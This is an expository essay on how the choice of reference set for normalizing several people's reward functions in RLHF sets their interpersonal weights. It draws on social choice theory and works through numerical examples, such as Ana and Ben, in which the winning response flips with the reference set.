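# Choosing the reference set of responses over which rewards are normalized

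## What normalizing rewards does to the weight each person gets

A reward function assigns a number to each response that a language model might give to a prompt, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers learn such functions from human judgements and then train the model towards responses that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When people disagree about what a good response is, a developer can learn one reward function per person, or per group of like-minded people, and add them up. The functions need a common scale before they are added. Normalization supplies one by dividing each person's rewards by how widely they spread over some collection of responses, called the reference set. The reference set, together with the weight each response gets in measuring the spread, forms the reference distribution, D. The choice of D determines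 how much each person counts in the sum.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

Most of the data are pairwise comparisons: an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The usual route from picks to numbers, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe in detail, is the Bradley–Terry model. In this model the probability that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

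$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Under the model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be picked. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being picked, and a difference of 2 raises that to 88%. Fitting the model means searching for the reward function r that makes the recorded picks most probable. In practice r is a neural network, so it also scores responses that no annotator has read.

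Standard RLHF pools everybody's comparisons and fits a single r. This hides the question of weights without removing it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a small case in which 70% of users value a response at 1, 30% value it at some large negative number, and everybody values the alternative at 0. Put the negative number at −10 and the average value is −2.3. Yet the response wins about 51% of its comparisons, because the 30% who detest it can reject it no more often than always, and so the pooled fit gives it a positive reward. The distortion is more general than this one case. For linear utilities and normally distributed data, Aouad and colleagues show that pooling weights each user by how variable that user's choices are, so that people with firm preferences count for less. (Their yardstick, the average utility, takes for granted that a 1 from one user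 means the same as a 1 from another.)

Separate reward functions at least make the weights explicit. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) learn these functions by giving each person their own parameters on top of a shared representation of responses, which helps when someone has supplied only a few comparisons. They also learn one function for each cluster of similar people. With either method, the developer has several rewards for each response and must decide how to add them.

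### Zero and unit are free

Economists use "utility function" for a numerical record of someone's preferences, including preferences between gambles. It has no natural zero or unit. If u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. So if we have only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob, an example from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

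The scale of a reward function doesn't matter when there is only one person, but it matters a great deal when several people's rewards are added together. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia point out in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy is best for the group, although that person's own best policy stays the same. Similarly, in game theory, rescaling one player's payoffs doesn't change a game's strategic structure, but it can change how much total welfare selfish play appears to waste, as *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) illustrates.

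Giving everyone the same rating scale does not help much, because annotators can still use different magnitudes and some rate more strictly than others, according to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022). Bradley–Terry fitting sets a unit through the noise in a person's choices. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the noise has the same effect on those choices as halving every reward difference. A careless annotator and one with weak preferences can therefore look alike.

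Adding people's reward functions therefore also requires choosing interpersonal weights. An interpersonal weight is the factor by which one person's reward differences are multiplied before they are added to everyone else's. A developer who adds the raw functions also makes this choice, by setting every weight to 1 in whatever units the fitting happened to produce.

### Range and variance normalization

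Range normalization rescales each person's rewards so that the worst response in the reference set gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\tilde u_i(a) = \frac{u_i(a) - \min_D u_i}{\max_D u_i - \min_D u_i}$$

Economists call this the zero-one rule. Relative utilitarianism ranks alternatives by the sum of utilities scaled this way, and *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) cites Dhillon and Mertens (1999) for it.

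Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation instead, usually after subtracting the mean:

$$\tilde u_i(a) = \frac{u_i(a) - \mathrm{mean}_D(u_i)}{\mathrm{sd}_D(u_i)}$$

The name comes from the result, which is that everybody's rewards have a variance of 1 over D.

Both formulas subtract something from person i's reward and divide by a measure of spread. Call the subtracted number c_i and the spread s_i(D), and compare the totals of two responses, a and b:

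$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(a) - c_i}{s_i(D)} - \sum_i \frac{u_i(b) - c_i}{s_i(D)} = \sum_i \frac{u_i(a) - u_i(b)}{s_i(D)}$$

The c_i have gone. Each was subtracted once from the person's score for a and once from the score for b, so neither the minimum nor the mean can ever affect the ranking of a sum. (They could matter under a rule that multiplied people's utilities or looked only at the worst-off.) What remains is a weighted sum of raw reward differences, with the interpersonal weight

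$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i(D)}$$

A person whose rewards spread widely over D gets a small weight, and a person whose rewards lie close together gets a large one.

Normalizing does remove the effect of the arbitrary unit. If Ana's function u is replaced by 10u + 3, her spread also grows tenfold, so her normalized rewards don't change. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove this property in *MO-GRPO* for variance normalization within a group of sampled responses. But each person's weight now depends on D, which isn't part of anyone's preferences.

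If someone is indifferent between all the responses in D, their spread is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a constant function like this unchanged, since no scaling could make it affect the ranking. Near-indifference is harder to handle. If Ana's rewards over D run from 0.50 to 0.51, range normalization multiplies her differences by 100 and gives her faint preference the same range as Ben's strong one. Training code commonly adds a small constant to the divisor, such as 10⁻⁴ in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), which prevents division by zero but does little about a spread of 0.01.

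Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance normalization, which equalizes spreads, as the best way to express a principle of "equal say". They mainly discuss a person torn between moral theories, but they think their arguments also bear on several people with different utilities. They leave open whether normalizing is a factual claim that people's utilities really do spread equally, a rule of fairness that keeps someone with enormously strong preferences from swaying every decision, or a way to reach an equitable agreement where no fact about the comparison exists. A developer who adopts any of these readings still has to choose the reference set D.

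### Before the sum or after it

One normalization used in reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with the kind above. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each of them. When there are several rewards, practitioners usually add them first. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result is the response's advantage, and training makes responses with a high advantage more likely.

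For the balance between people this does nothing. The difference between two responses becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i \big(u_i(a) - u_i(b)\big)}{\mathrm{sd}_D\big(\sum_i u_i\big)}$$

and the divisor is a single number for everybody. It can make training on one prompt push harder than training on another, but on any given prompt Ana and Ben keep the relative weights they had. If the fitting left Ben's rewards ten times as large as Ana's, they stay ten times as large.

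MO-GRPO reverses the order by normalizing each reward over the group before adding them. GDPO, developed at Nvidia (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), does the same and then normalizes the sum over the whole training batch. This last step divides everything by one number, so it doesn't change the relative weights set by the earlier step. In both methods the rewards represent objectives such as accuracy or correct formatting rather than people, but the algebra is the same.

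Ichihara and colleagues calculate the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, it equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Normalizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

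In their translation experiment, they trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example it returned a simple English sentence instead of Japanese. Normalizing each reward before combining them gave scores of 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred these translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's. Equalizing the influence of the two objectives therefore helped, according to a judge independent of both, but it is hard to see who could be that judge when the rewards belong to people who disagree.

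Normalizing each reward before summing also discards how far apart the responses scored, which is easiest to see in a group of two. Liu and colleagues consider two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 whether it leads on one reward or on both. Normalizing each reward first gives 0.71 if it leads on one and 1.41 if it leads on both, which they count as a gain in information. But with two responses, any reward that distinguishes them becomes plus and minus 0.71, however large or small the original gap. If each reward came from a different person, the sum would be a majority vote that ignored how strongly each person preferred a response.

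### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben have each given enough comparisons for a developer to learn their reward functions. A prompt has four possible responses, x, y, z and w.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| w | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Ana prefers x to y by 1 and Ben prefers y to x by 1, so x and y tie on the raw numbers and the choice between them depends entirely on the weights.

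Suppose the model happens to sample x, y and z, and the developer takes these three as the reference set. Ana's rewards run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, and her weight is 1/2. Ben's run from 0 to 1, so his weight is 1. Now suppose that the model samples w in place of z. Ana's rewards run from 0 to 1 and her weight is 1, while Ben's run from −1 to 1 and his weight is 1/2. Range normalization gives these scores:

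| Response | Ana, over {x, y, z} | Ben, over {x, y, z} | Sum | Ana, over {x, y, w} | Ben, over {x, y, w} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0.5 | **1.5** |
| y | 0.5 | 1 | **1.5** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| z | 0 | 0.5 | **0.5** | – | – | – |
| w | – | – | – | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** |

y wins when z is in the reference set and x wins when w is, even though neither person's rewards changed. The weight formula gives the same result, since x's score minus y's is (1/2)(1) − (1)(1) = −0.5 with z and (1)(1) − (1/2)(1) = +0.5 with w.

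Ana's dislike of z stretches her range, which halves the weight of her preference for x over y, even though z comes last in the sum. Ben's dislike of w does the same to him. Variance normalization has the same problem. The standard deviations are 0.82 for Ana and 0.41 for Ben with z in the set, and they swap when w replaces z, so the winner still flips. Using all four responses as the reference set gives both people the same spread and restores the tie. Normalizing only the final sum would have kept x and y tied throughout, because it doesn't change the raw weights, but the outcome would have depended on meaningless units.

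The developer can't compute anyone's weight until D is settled, which takes several decisions, each depending on the one before. The first is which alternatives count, and theorems about irrelevant alternatives like z and w limit what any answer can achieve. The developer then chooses a measure of spread and how heavily to weight each alternative in it, and decides whether Ana and Ben each get one scale per prompt or one for all prompts. The responses have to come from some model, which changes during training, so the developer must also pick that model and decide when to stop updating the scale. The next question is whether fixed points or ranks would work better than any measure of spread. Finally, the developer should swap the reference set for another reasonable one and check whether the winner changes.

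## Deciding which alternatives count: the sampled responses, all situations, or every conceivable outcome

Whether z and w belong in the reference set depends on what the developer hopes to achieve by normalizing. The narrowest set is the menu, which for a language model means the responses sampled for one prompt. A wider set includes all the situations the model might face, weighted by their probability. The widest includes every conceivable outcome, reachable or not.

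### Three reasons to normalize

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave open whether the aim is description, fairness or agreement, and each aim places different requirements on the reference set. A developer who uses range normalization for description must believe that Ana's best and worst outcomes really are as far apart as Ben's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman as holding that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's utilities if "utility" just means strength of preference.

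A normalization meant to describe how strong people's preferences are can't depend on which responses were sampled. If Ana's preference for x over y is as strong as Ben's for y over x, it stays as strong when the model happens to produce w instead of z. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accordingly think that a normalization meant to describe how moral theories compare should stay the same in every decision, which rules out normalizing over only the sampled responses.

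The fairness aim is meant to address the "utility monster", someone whose preferences are strong enough to settle every question. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) adds the worry that people could overshadow others by strategically reporting extremely high utilities. Fairness alone doesn't determine the reference set, because it could mean equal influence over each decision or over all decisions taken together.

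Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest range voting, on one understanding of it, as an example of agreement where there is no fact to describe. Each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1, and the highest total wins. Nobody has to believe that one voter's 1 equals another's. In such cases the reference set is a convention, and it seems reasonable to want one that the people concerned can check and would accept before knowing whom it favours.

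Developers can rarely claim the descriptive aim. The unit of a fitted reward function comes from the noise in a person's choices, so the comparisons provide no evidence that two people's utilities are equally spread. Fairness and agreement are more realistic aims, and they change the case for each reference set.

### The menu

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed using the menu, the set of actions available in a situation, to compare moral theories when people are unsure which to follow. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, the best available action has the same maximum degree of rightness under every theory, and the worst has the same minimum degree. If a theory ranks all the available actions equally, they all count as maximally right. This is range normalization with D set to the menu.

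Normalizing over the menu of sampled responses is simple in practice. A developer samples eight responses, scores them with Ana's and Ben's reward functions, and finds each person's highest and lowest score. The developer needs no information about other prompts and doesn't have to decide what else might have been possible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the menu but accept that it is much easier to use.

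There is also an argument of principle for a narrow reference set. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, recall Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. What is fair to choose can depend on what else is available. A model's refusal may be the right response when the only alternative is dangerous, but a poor one when a safe and helpful answer is available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise a related problem for the widest reference set: on many moral views, an option has no single value independent of the other options. The argument has less force for learned rewards, though, because the usual reward function scores each response to a prompt separately and so misses this dependence whichever reference set the developer picks.

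The drawback of normalizing over the menu of available options is that every decision then has equal stakes for everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of choosing between lying and telling the truth, which might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. If the best and worst options must be equally far apart for both, the normalized values can't represent that difference.

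Peitler and Schlag give a more dramatic example, which they credit to Pearce. Five children face two alternatives. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. With only x and y in the reference set, range normalization assigns 1 to each child's preferred alternative and 0 to the other. So x beats y by 4 points to 1, even though the four children gain only one toy each and the fifth dies.

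Peitler and Schlag then add four alternatives that are possible but not on the menu. In each, one of the first four children dies and everybody else gets 1,001 toys. Suppose that losing one toy costs a child a thousandth of the distance between the best outcome and death, and that the fifth child's life under y is worth close to 1. Now x scores 4 and y scores about 4 × 0.999 + 1 = 4.996. The extra alternatives change the answer even though nobody can choose them, because one toy makes little difference on a scale that includes death.

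A learned reward function already contains some of this information. If Ana's function gives two responses almost the same score on one prompt, and scores of −3 and 4 on another, the developer can see that she cares far more about which response is chosen on the second prompt. Normalizing over the menu removes that difference. It can also lead to cycles, in which the method picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

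### All the situations the model might face

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call normalization over the menu "narrow" and contrast it with "broad" normalization over all decision situations, terms they take from Sen. On their preferred version of the broad account, a person's spread is its expected value across all the option sets that might come up. For range normalization, this gives

$$s_i = \sum_S P(S)\,\Big(\max_{a \in S} u_i(a) - \min_{a \in S} u_i(a)\Big)$$

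where S is an option set, such as the possible responses to one prompt, and P(S) is the probability of facing it. Each person has one scale for everything. A prompt on which Ana's rewards hardly differ remains a low-stakes prompt for Ana.

Consider two equally likely prompts, each with two responses. On a question about end-of-life care, Ana prefers a to b by 10 and Ben prefers b to a by 1. On the layout of a recipe, Ana prefers c to d by 1 and Ben prefers d to c by 10. Narrow normalization turns each difference into 1, so both prompts end in a tie. On the broad account, Ana and Ben each have an expected range of (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Their weights are therefore equal, so a wins the first prompt and d wins the second.

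Both people are better off with the broad scale. Compared with losing on both prompts, Ana gains 10 with the broad scale, while with coin tosses she can expect to gain 5 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, or 5.5 in total. The same holds for Ben. Since each does better by their own measure, the argument holds without comparing Ana's units with Ben's. But it depends on people caring most about different things, and someone who only ever faces one of the decisions may not benefit.

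The broad account leaves the developer to choose P. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the natural choice, the decision-maker's current credences (how likely they now think each option set is), because credences change as people learn and act, and the scale would change with them. Suppose the developer starts by treating the two prompts as equally likely and then finds that 90% of real traffic concerns end-of-life care. Ana's expected range rises from 5.5 to 9.1 and Ben's falls from 5.5 to 1.9. Ana's weight was equal to Ben's and is now about 21% of it, although neither has changed their mind. If they prefer different responses to another prompt, each by 1, the result changes from a tie to Ben's preferred response.

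The decision-maker may also have to choose A while knowing that, once they have chosen it, the new scale will make them wish they had chosen B. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose using the decision-maker's "fundamental prior", the unchanging credences that person would start from before any evidence. They leave the question open. Different decision-makers have different priors, so the normalization still varies from one to another, and the rest of their argument would still hold if current credences were used instead.

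Ana and Ben may also disagree about which situations are likely. If each used their own probabilities, they would be measuring their spreads over different distributions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that anyone who adds up people's preferences under uncertainty already has to assume one set of probabilities for the group, so the broad account adds no new assumption. Without a shared set, the group's preferences can't both be coherent and respect unanimous agreement, a result they take from the philosopher John Broome.

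A company has no credences that predate all evidence. The nearest practical equivalent is probably a distribution over prompts that the developer fixes in advance and can defend without considering whose weight it raises. Peitler and Schlag discuss a method in which the set of relevant outcomes comes from outside the theory, and warn that a planner who could handpick this set could justify nearly any decision. A developer choosing P has the same freedom, and could make Ana count for less by filling the distribution with prompts she feels strongly about.

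Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that the broad account is hard to apply, because it requires people to know roughly where an option lies among all the options they might ever face, and often they have very little idea. They reply that they are offering a criterion of what is right rather than a procedure for finding it. A developer needs a procedure, but is also better placed to carry one out than a person torn between moral theories. They can draw prompts from P, sample responses to each, score them and average the ranges. Sampling error and bad reward models remain problems, but the calculation is feasible once P is chosen.

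### Every conceivable outcome

The widest reference set avoids having to choose probabilities, at least for range normalization, which uses only the best and worst alternatives. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gives axioms for relative utilitarianism and opens by quoting an argument that we can tell which of two people has the stronger preference between two alternatives only by looking at how both people compare them with other alternatives.

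These other alternatives must be extreme enough. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Dhillon and Mertens assume a set containing the alternatives of interest plus each person's best and worst alternatives from a "universal" set. Then 0 and 1 mean the worst and best that could ever happen to someone, regardless of which responses are sampled. Of the three candidates, this one fits the descriptive aim most naturally, because the claim that everyone's best possible outcome is equally far from their worst at least makes sense, whereas the same claim about eight sampled responses would be absurd.

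But people can have strong preferences about things that no decision will ever affect. Take Ana and Ben with all four responses from x to w in the reference set. Their ranges are both 2, so x and y tie. Now suppose that Ana also wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars, and that an odd number would be worth 8 to her. Ben doesn't care. Over all conceivable outcomes, Ana's utility runs from −1, for response z with an even number, to 9, for response x with an odd number. Her range is 10 and her weight is 1/10, while Ben's weight is still 1/2. The comparison of x with y becomes

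$$\tfrac{1}{10}(1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = -0.4$$

and y wins. No response changes the number of stars, yet Ana now has a fifth of Ben's influence on every practical question.

Normalization makes Ana's other preferences count for less, because her extreme wish stretches her range. If anyone benefits, it is Ben, who has no such wish. The wish could make Ana a utility monster if the developer instead added raw utilities and the stars were attainable. At the limit, a person who always wants more of something, without bound, has no best outcome and an infinite range, so none of their finite preferences would count.

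Range normalization rewards Ana for hiding her extreme preference about the stars, which can't be satisfied anyway. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong notes that no normalization is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship. The widest reference set seems especially vulnerable to lying, though, because nobody could check a claim about the stars against Ana's choices.

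The broad account handles the same case much better because it measures the range within each option set. If the number of stars is the same for every option in a set, the stars add the same amount to each of Ana's utilities and don't change the range. Suppose one option set in a thousand let somebody choose the number of stars, and the rest offered only the four responses. Ana's expected range would be 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 10 = 2.008. Her weight would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.498, because such an option set is so improbable.

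For language models, using "every conceivable response" has a more practical problem. The set contains every string of text up to some length, and the developer would have to find the strings that Ana's reward function scores highest and lowest. These are likely to be strange texts, unlike anything she compared, so her comparisons provide little evidence about how they should be scored. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly argues that enumerating all possible actions or policies is often infeasible and may be open to exploitation by an adversary. The commenter prefers a method that works with samples.

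Gonczarowski and Segev trim the set by measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, which contains the alternatives, and lotteries between them, for which no other option makes one person better off without making another worse off. In the example, everybody prefers y to z and x to w, so neither z nor w is on the frontier. Ana's and Ben's ranges are both 1, and x and y tie whether the model samples z, w or both. The economist Kenneth Arrow had called summing range-normalized utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because alternatives like z can affect the result.

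Using only outcomes on the frontier also removes the effect of the stars, as long as nobody minds an odd number. An outcome with an even number is then worse for Ana and no better for Ben, so it is excluded. But suppose Ben prefers an even number by 0.01. His favourite outcome is now y with an even number, so that outcome is on the frontier, and it gives Ana a utility of 0. Her best outcome is still worth 9, so Ben's slight preference increases her range from 1 to 9. The frontier also grows as people are added, because a response is excluded only if some alternative is at least as good for everyone. With thousands of users who disagree about most things, restricting the set to the frontier may remove very little.

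### How good is the best possible outcome?

Many people would find it more natural to count the outcomes that somebody could actually bring about, a set between the menu and everything conceivable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, allow an option to be either a single act or a whole plan of action, and Armstrong uses whole plans. His alternatives are policies, which specify what to do in each situation, and a utility function's range runs from the expected utility of the worst policy to that of the best. If no policy can affect the number of stars, Ana's wish has no effect on her range.

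Despite the different starting point, this brings back the broad account. The best policy for Ana simply gives her favourite response to every prompt, and the worst gives her least favourite. Writing π(k) for a policy's response to prompt k, and P(k) for the probability of that prompt,

$$\max_\pi \sum_k P(k)\,u_i(\pi(k)) - \min_\pi \sum_k P(k)\,u_i(\pi(k)) = \sum_k P(k)\,\Big(\max_a u_i(a) - \min_a u_i(a)\Big)$$

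where a runs over the possible responses to prompt k. The right-hand side is the expected range from before. The step assumes that the policy can answer each prompt separately and that its answers don't change which prompts arrive.

One commenter objected that Armstrong's rule would let extremely far-fetched counterfactuals determine what we do. Armstrong replied that he uses the expected utility of following a policy, not the greatest possible utility, which makes the problem less severe. But he still has to say which policies are possible, since the best policy could be the best that a human could realistically carry out or the best that an unlimited agent could.

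Armstrong's own answer in discussion was the realistic reading, which compares the best that the person could do with the worst. The choice of reading can greatly change people's relative weights. Suppose someone values happiness in direct proportion to its amount and realistically controls one eight-billionth of the universe's resources. An unlimited agent would control all of them, so this person's range is about 8 billion times larger on the unlimited reading. Someone whose utility levels off quickly might have a range only 2 or 100 times larger. Switching from the realistic reading to the unlimited one would therefore cut the first person's weight relative to the second's by a factor of between 80 million and 4 billion.

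The realistic reading also has the odd consequence that two people with identical values but different abilities get different weights, because they can bring about different things. The weight formula makes the more capable one count for less. Armstrong defended the reading by arguing that the range should include the full effect of a person switching from opposing a goal to pursuing it, even if that person is about to program an AI. He suggested imagining the AI asking whether to maximize the utility function, and normalizing the gap between "yes" and "no". This seems to give up much of what made the reading realistic, since an AI might do far more on request than the person could do alone.

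Either way, the scale depends on when it is fixed. Armstrong accepted this and gave an example. Utility u will be settled at 0 or 1 within a day, and afterwards nothing can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. Utility v will be 1 if a person repeats the same action every day for ten years, and 0 otherwise. Today both have a range of about 1. In two days, if the person has kept up the action, v will still have a range of 1, but the range of u will have shrunk to around 10⁻¹⁰, so renormalizing would increase its weight ten-billion-fold. Armstrong would normalize only once, at a chosen time. His critic replied that people would then almost certainly come to regret the weights they had fixed, which suggested a flaw in the idea. Armstrong thought the problem unavoidable for any method based on expected future differences. Going back to some idealized earlier moment would still mean choosing a time.

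The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose Ana cares about the quality of mathematical proofs and Ben about the politeness of greetings. As models improve, the best available proof gets better while the best greeting stays about the same. If the worst responses stay as bad as before, Ana's range grows, so she gets less weight on both proofs and greetings. A developer who says that D contains the "possible" responses therefore has to specify which model they mean and at what date.

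### Matching the set to the purpose

For a system that answers many different prompts, normalizing over all situations is the fairest choice. It gives people more influence where they care more, and it can be estimated from samples. Normalizing over the sampled responses is easier to defend when a decision stands alone, or when the people affected want equal influence over each decision and accept that this ignores the stakes. Normalizing over every conceivable outcome makes most sense as part of a factual claim about utilities, but developers have the least evidence for that claim.

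| Purpose | Menu | All situations, with a fixed prior | Every conceivable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how utilities really compare | Unsuitable, because the scale changes with the sample | Coherent if people's expected spreads really are equal, but the prior needs a justification | Coherent if everybody's best and worst outcomes really are equally far apart |
| Be fair, whatever the true comparison | Equal influence over each decision, however little it matters to someone | Equal spread on average, with more influence on high-stakes prompts | Penalizes people with strong wishes that nothing can satisfy |
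| Agree on a scale where no true one exists | Easy to measure and check | Requires agreement on the prior before anyone sees the weights | Requires agreement on what is conceivable, with extremes that nobody can verify |

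## How alternatives nobody would choose can change the result

With range normalization, a response that everybody considers bad can determine which of two good responses wins. If the developer normalizes over the menu, the winner can change when the model samples a different bad response. If the developer normalizes over a wider setting, the winner can change when somebody revises their opinion of a response that the model never sampled. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group ranking, has a separate condition that rules out each effect. No rule can meet both conditions along with a few other modest requirements.

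### Two kinds of independence

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a group's ranking of a menu can't depend on people's preferences about alternatives outside it. If the menu is x, y and z, and Ana changes her mind about w, the group's ranking of x, y and z must stay the same.

Menu independence concerns availability. Nobody changes their mind, but an alternative leaves the menu. Under menu independence, those that remain must keep their order.

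Normalizing over the menu satisfies IIA, because the calculation never uses anything outside the menu, but it violates menu independence, as Ana and Ben's case showed. Normalizing over a fixed setting satisfies menu independence, because everybody keeps the same weight whatever is on the menu. It violates IIA, because that weight depends on opinions about responses that may not be available.

People often use "IIA" for a stronger condition, under which the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. Peitler and Schlag call this binary IIA and say it needs both weaker conditions. Menu independence lets us shrink the menu to x and y without changing their order, and IIA then makes that order depend only on preferences between the two. Arrow stated only IIA in his impossibility theorem, but he also assumed that choices from every menu follow a single ranking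 of all alternatives, which is menu independence. Peitler and Schlag know of only one earlier writer who pointed this out, Sen in 1993.

One alternative dominates another if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. A group has no reason to choose a dominated alternative, but under range normalization, adding or removing one can change the result. Gonczarowski and Segev trace this objection to Arrow's 1951 book.

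A small example comes from Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*. Two people have the following range-normalized utilities for three alternatives:

| Alternative | First person | Second person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

a wins. Now raise the first person's value for b from 0 to 1/2. The sum for b becomes 3/2 and b wins, although the first person still prefers a to b and the second still prefers b to a. The order switches as soon as the first person's value for b passes 1/3.

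The first person's preferences are consistent with either liking b more than before or disliking c more. Since the zero and unit are arbitrary, we can double the new values (1, 1/2, 0) and subtract 1, which gives (1, 0, −1). Compared with the original (1, 0, 0), the values of a and b are the same and c has fallen by 1. On this description, the first person came to dislike c more, which doubled their range and halved the weight of their preference for a over b. Throughout, a dominates c. If only a and b are on the menu and the developer normalizes over all three, this plainly violates IIA.

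Under range normalization, the problem disappears if everybody sorts alternatives into just two classes, good and bad. The range is then always 1 for anyone who isn't indifferent, and adding the utilities is the same as counting approvals. Brandl and Brandt show that when people and the group all rank gambles by expected utility, these two-valued preferences are the only ones for which a rule can treat people equally, respect unanimity and satisfy IIA. A developer could collect such preferences by asking only whether each response is acceptable, but would lose all information about how good or bad it is. The problem remains under variance normalization. Someone who accepts one response in ten has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a weight of 3.33, compared with 0.5 and 2 for someone who accepts half of them, and adding more unacceptable responses would change both weights.

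### Going round in circles

Violating menu independence can make a group's choices circular. On a menu of two responses, range normalization turns every nonzero difference into 1, and variance normalization turns it into 2, whatever its original size. Everyone who isn't indifferent then has the same influence, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote.

Majority votes can go in circles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates. Three people rank three alternatives:

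- Person 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Person 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Person 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C by the same margin, with the votes of persons 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of persons 2 and 3. Whichever response the developer picks, two of the three people would prefer another one.

The circle disappears if the developer measures everybody's range once over all three alternatives. Each person then gives 1 to their favourite, 0 to the one they like least, and a value in between to the other. Call these in-between values m₁, m₂ and m₃. A scores 1 + m₃, B scores 1 + m₁ and C scores 1 + m₂. The winner depends on how much people like their second choices, but A can't outscore B, B outscore C and C outscore A all at once. The pairwise votes formed a circle because the developer was in effect using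 new weights for each pair.

Changing the measure of spread would not help. In an appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical normalization leads to cycles if one applies it menu by menu. They state the result for a person who divides their confidence between three moral theories, but the columns could equally be groups of users:

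| Option | R (40%) | S (30%) | T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options, a normalization can depend only on which one each group prefers. It has to treat the groups alike, so we can assume it gives 1 to each group's preferred option and 0 to the other. B then beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, and C beats B by the same margin, but A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

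When all three options share one scale, the groups already have equal ranges and equal variances, so their numbers need no rescaling. The weighted totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. Only the pairwise result between A and C changes, because R prefers C by 2 while S and T each prefer A by 1, and the pairwise votes did not count the sizes of those preferences.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the cycle as a reason against normalizing over the menu, though perhaps not a decisive one. The cycle may not matter for a choice that happens only once, but it matters more when a developer compares each new version of a model's behaviour with the current one. With the three people above, the developer could replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, each time with majority support, and end up where they started. Peitler and Schlag make a similar point about governments, which often decide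 on policies one at a time, and recommend a menu-independent rule for them.

### Why no rule satisfies both conditions

Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy both IIA and menu independence if it must also meet three requirements. The group's preferences must be rational, meaning that they are complete and consistent and rank gambles by expected utility. The rule must be anonymous, meaning that it doesn't matter who holds which preferences. And the rule must satisfy the strong Pareto condition. If everybody thinks x is at least as good as y, the group must too, and if somebody also strictly prefers x, so must the group.

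For three people, if the rule also treats all alternatives alike, the circular votes show that a two-to-one split must be a tie. Under IIA and menu independence, the rule can consider only how many people prefer x to y and how many prefer y to x. If the majority always won a two-to-one split, the votes of the three people above would produce a cycle, and if the minority always won, the cycle would run the other way.

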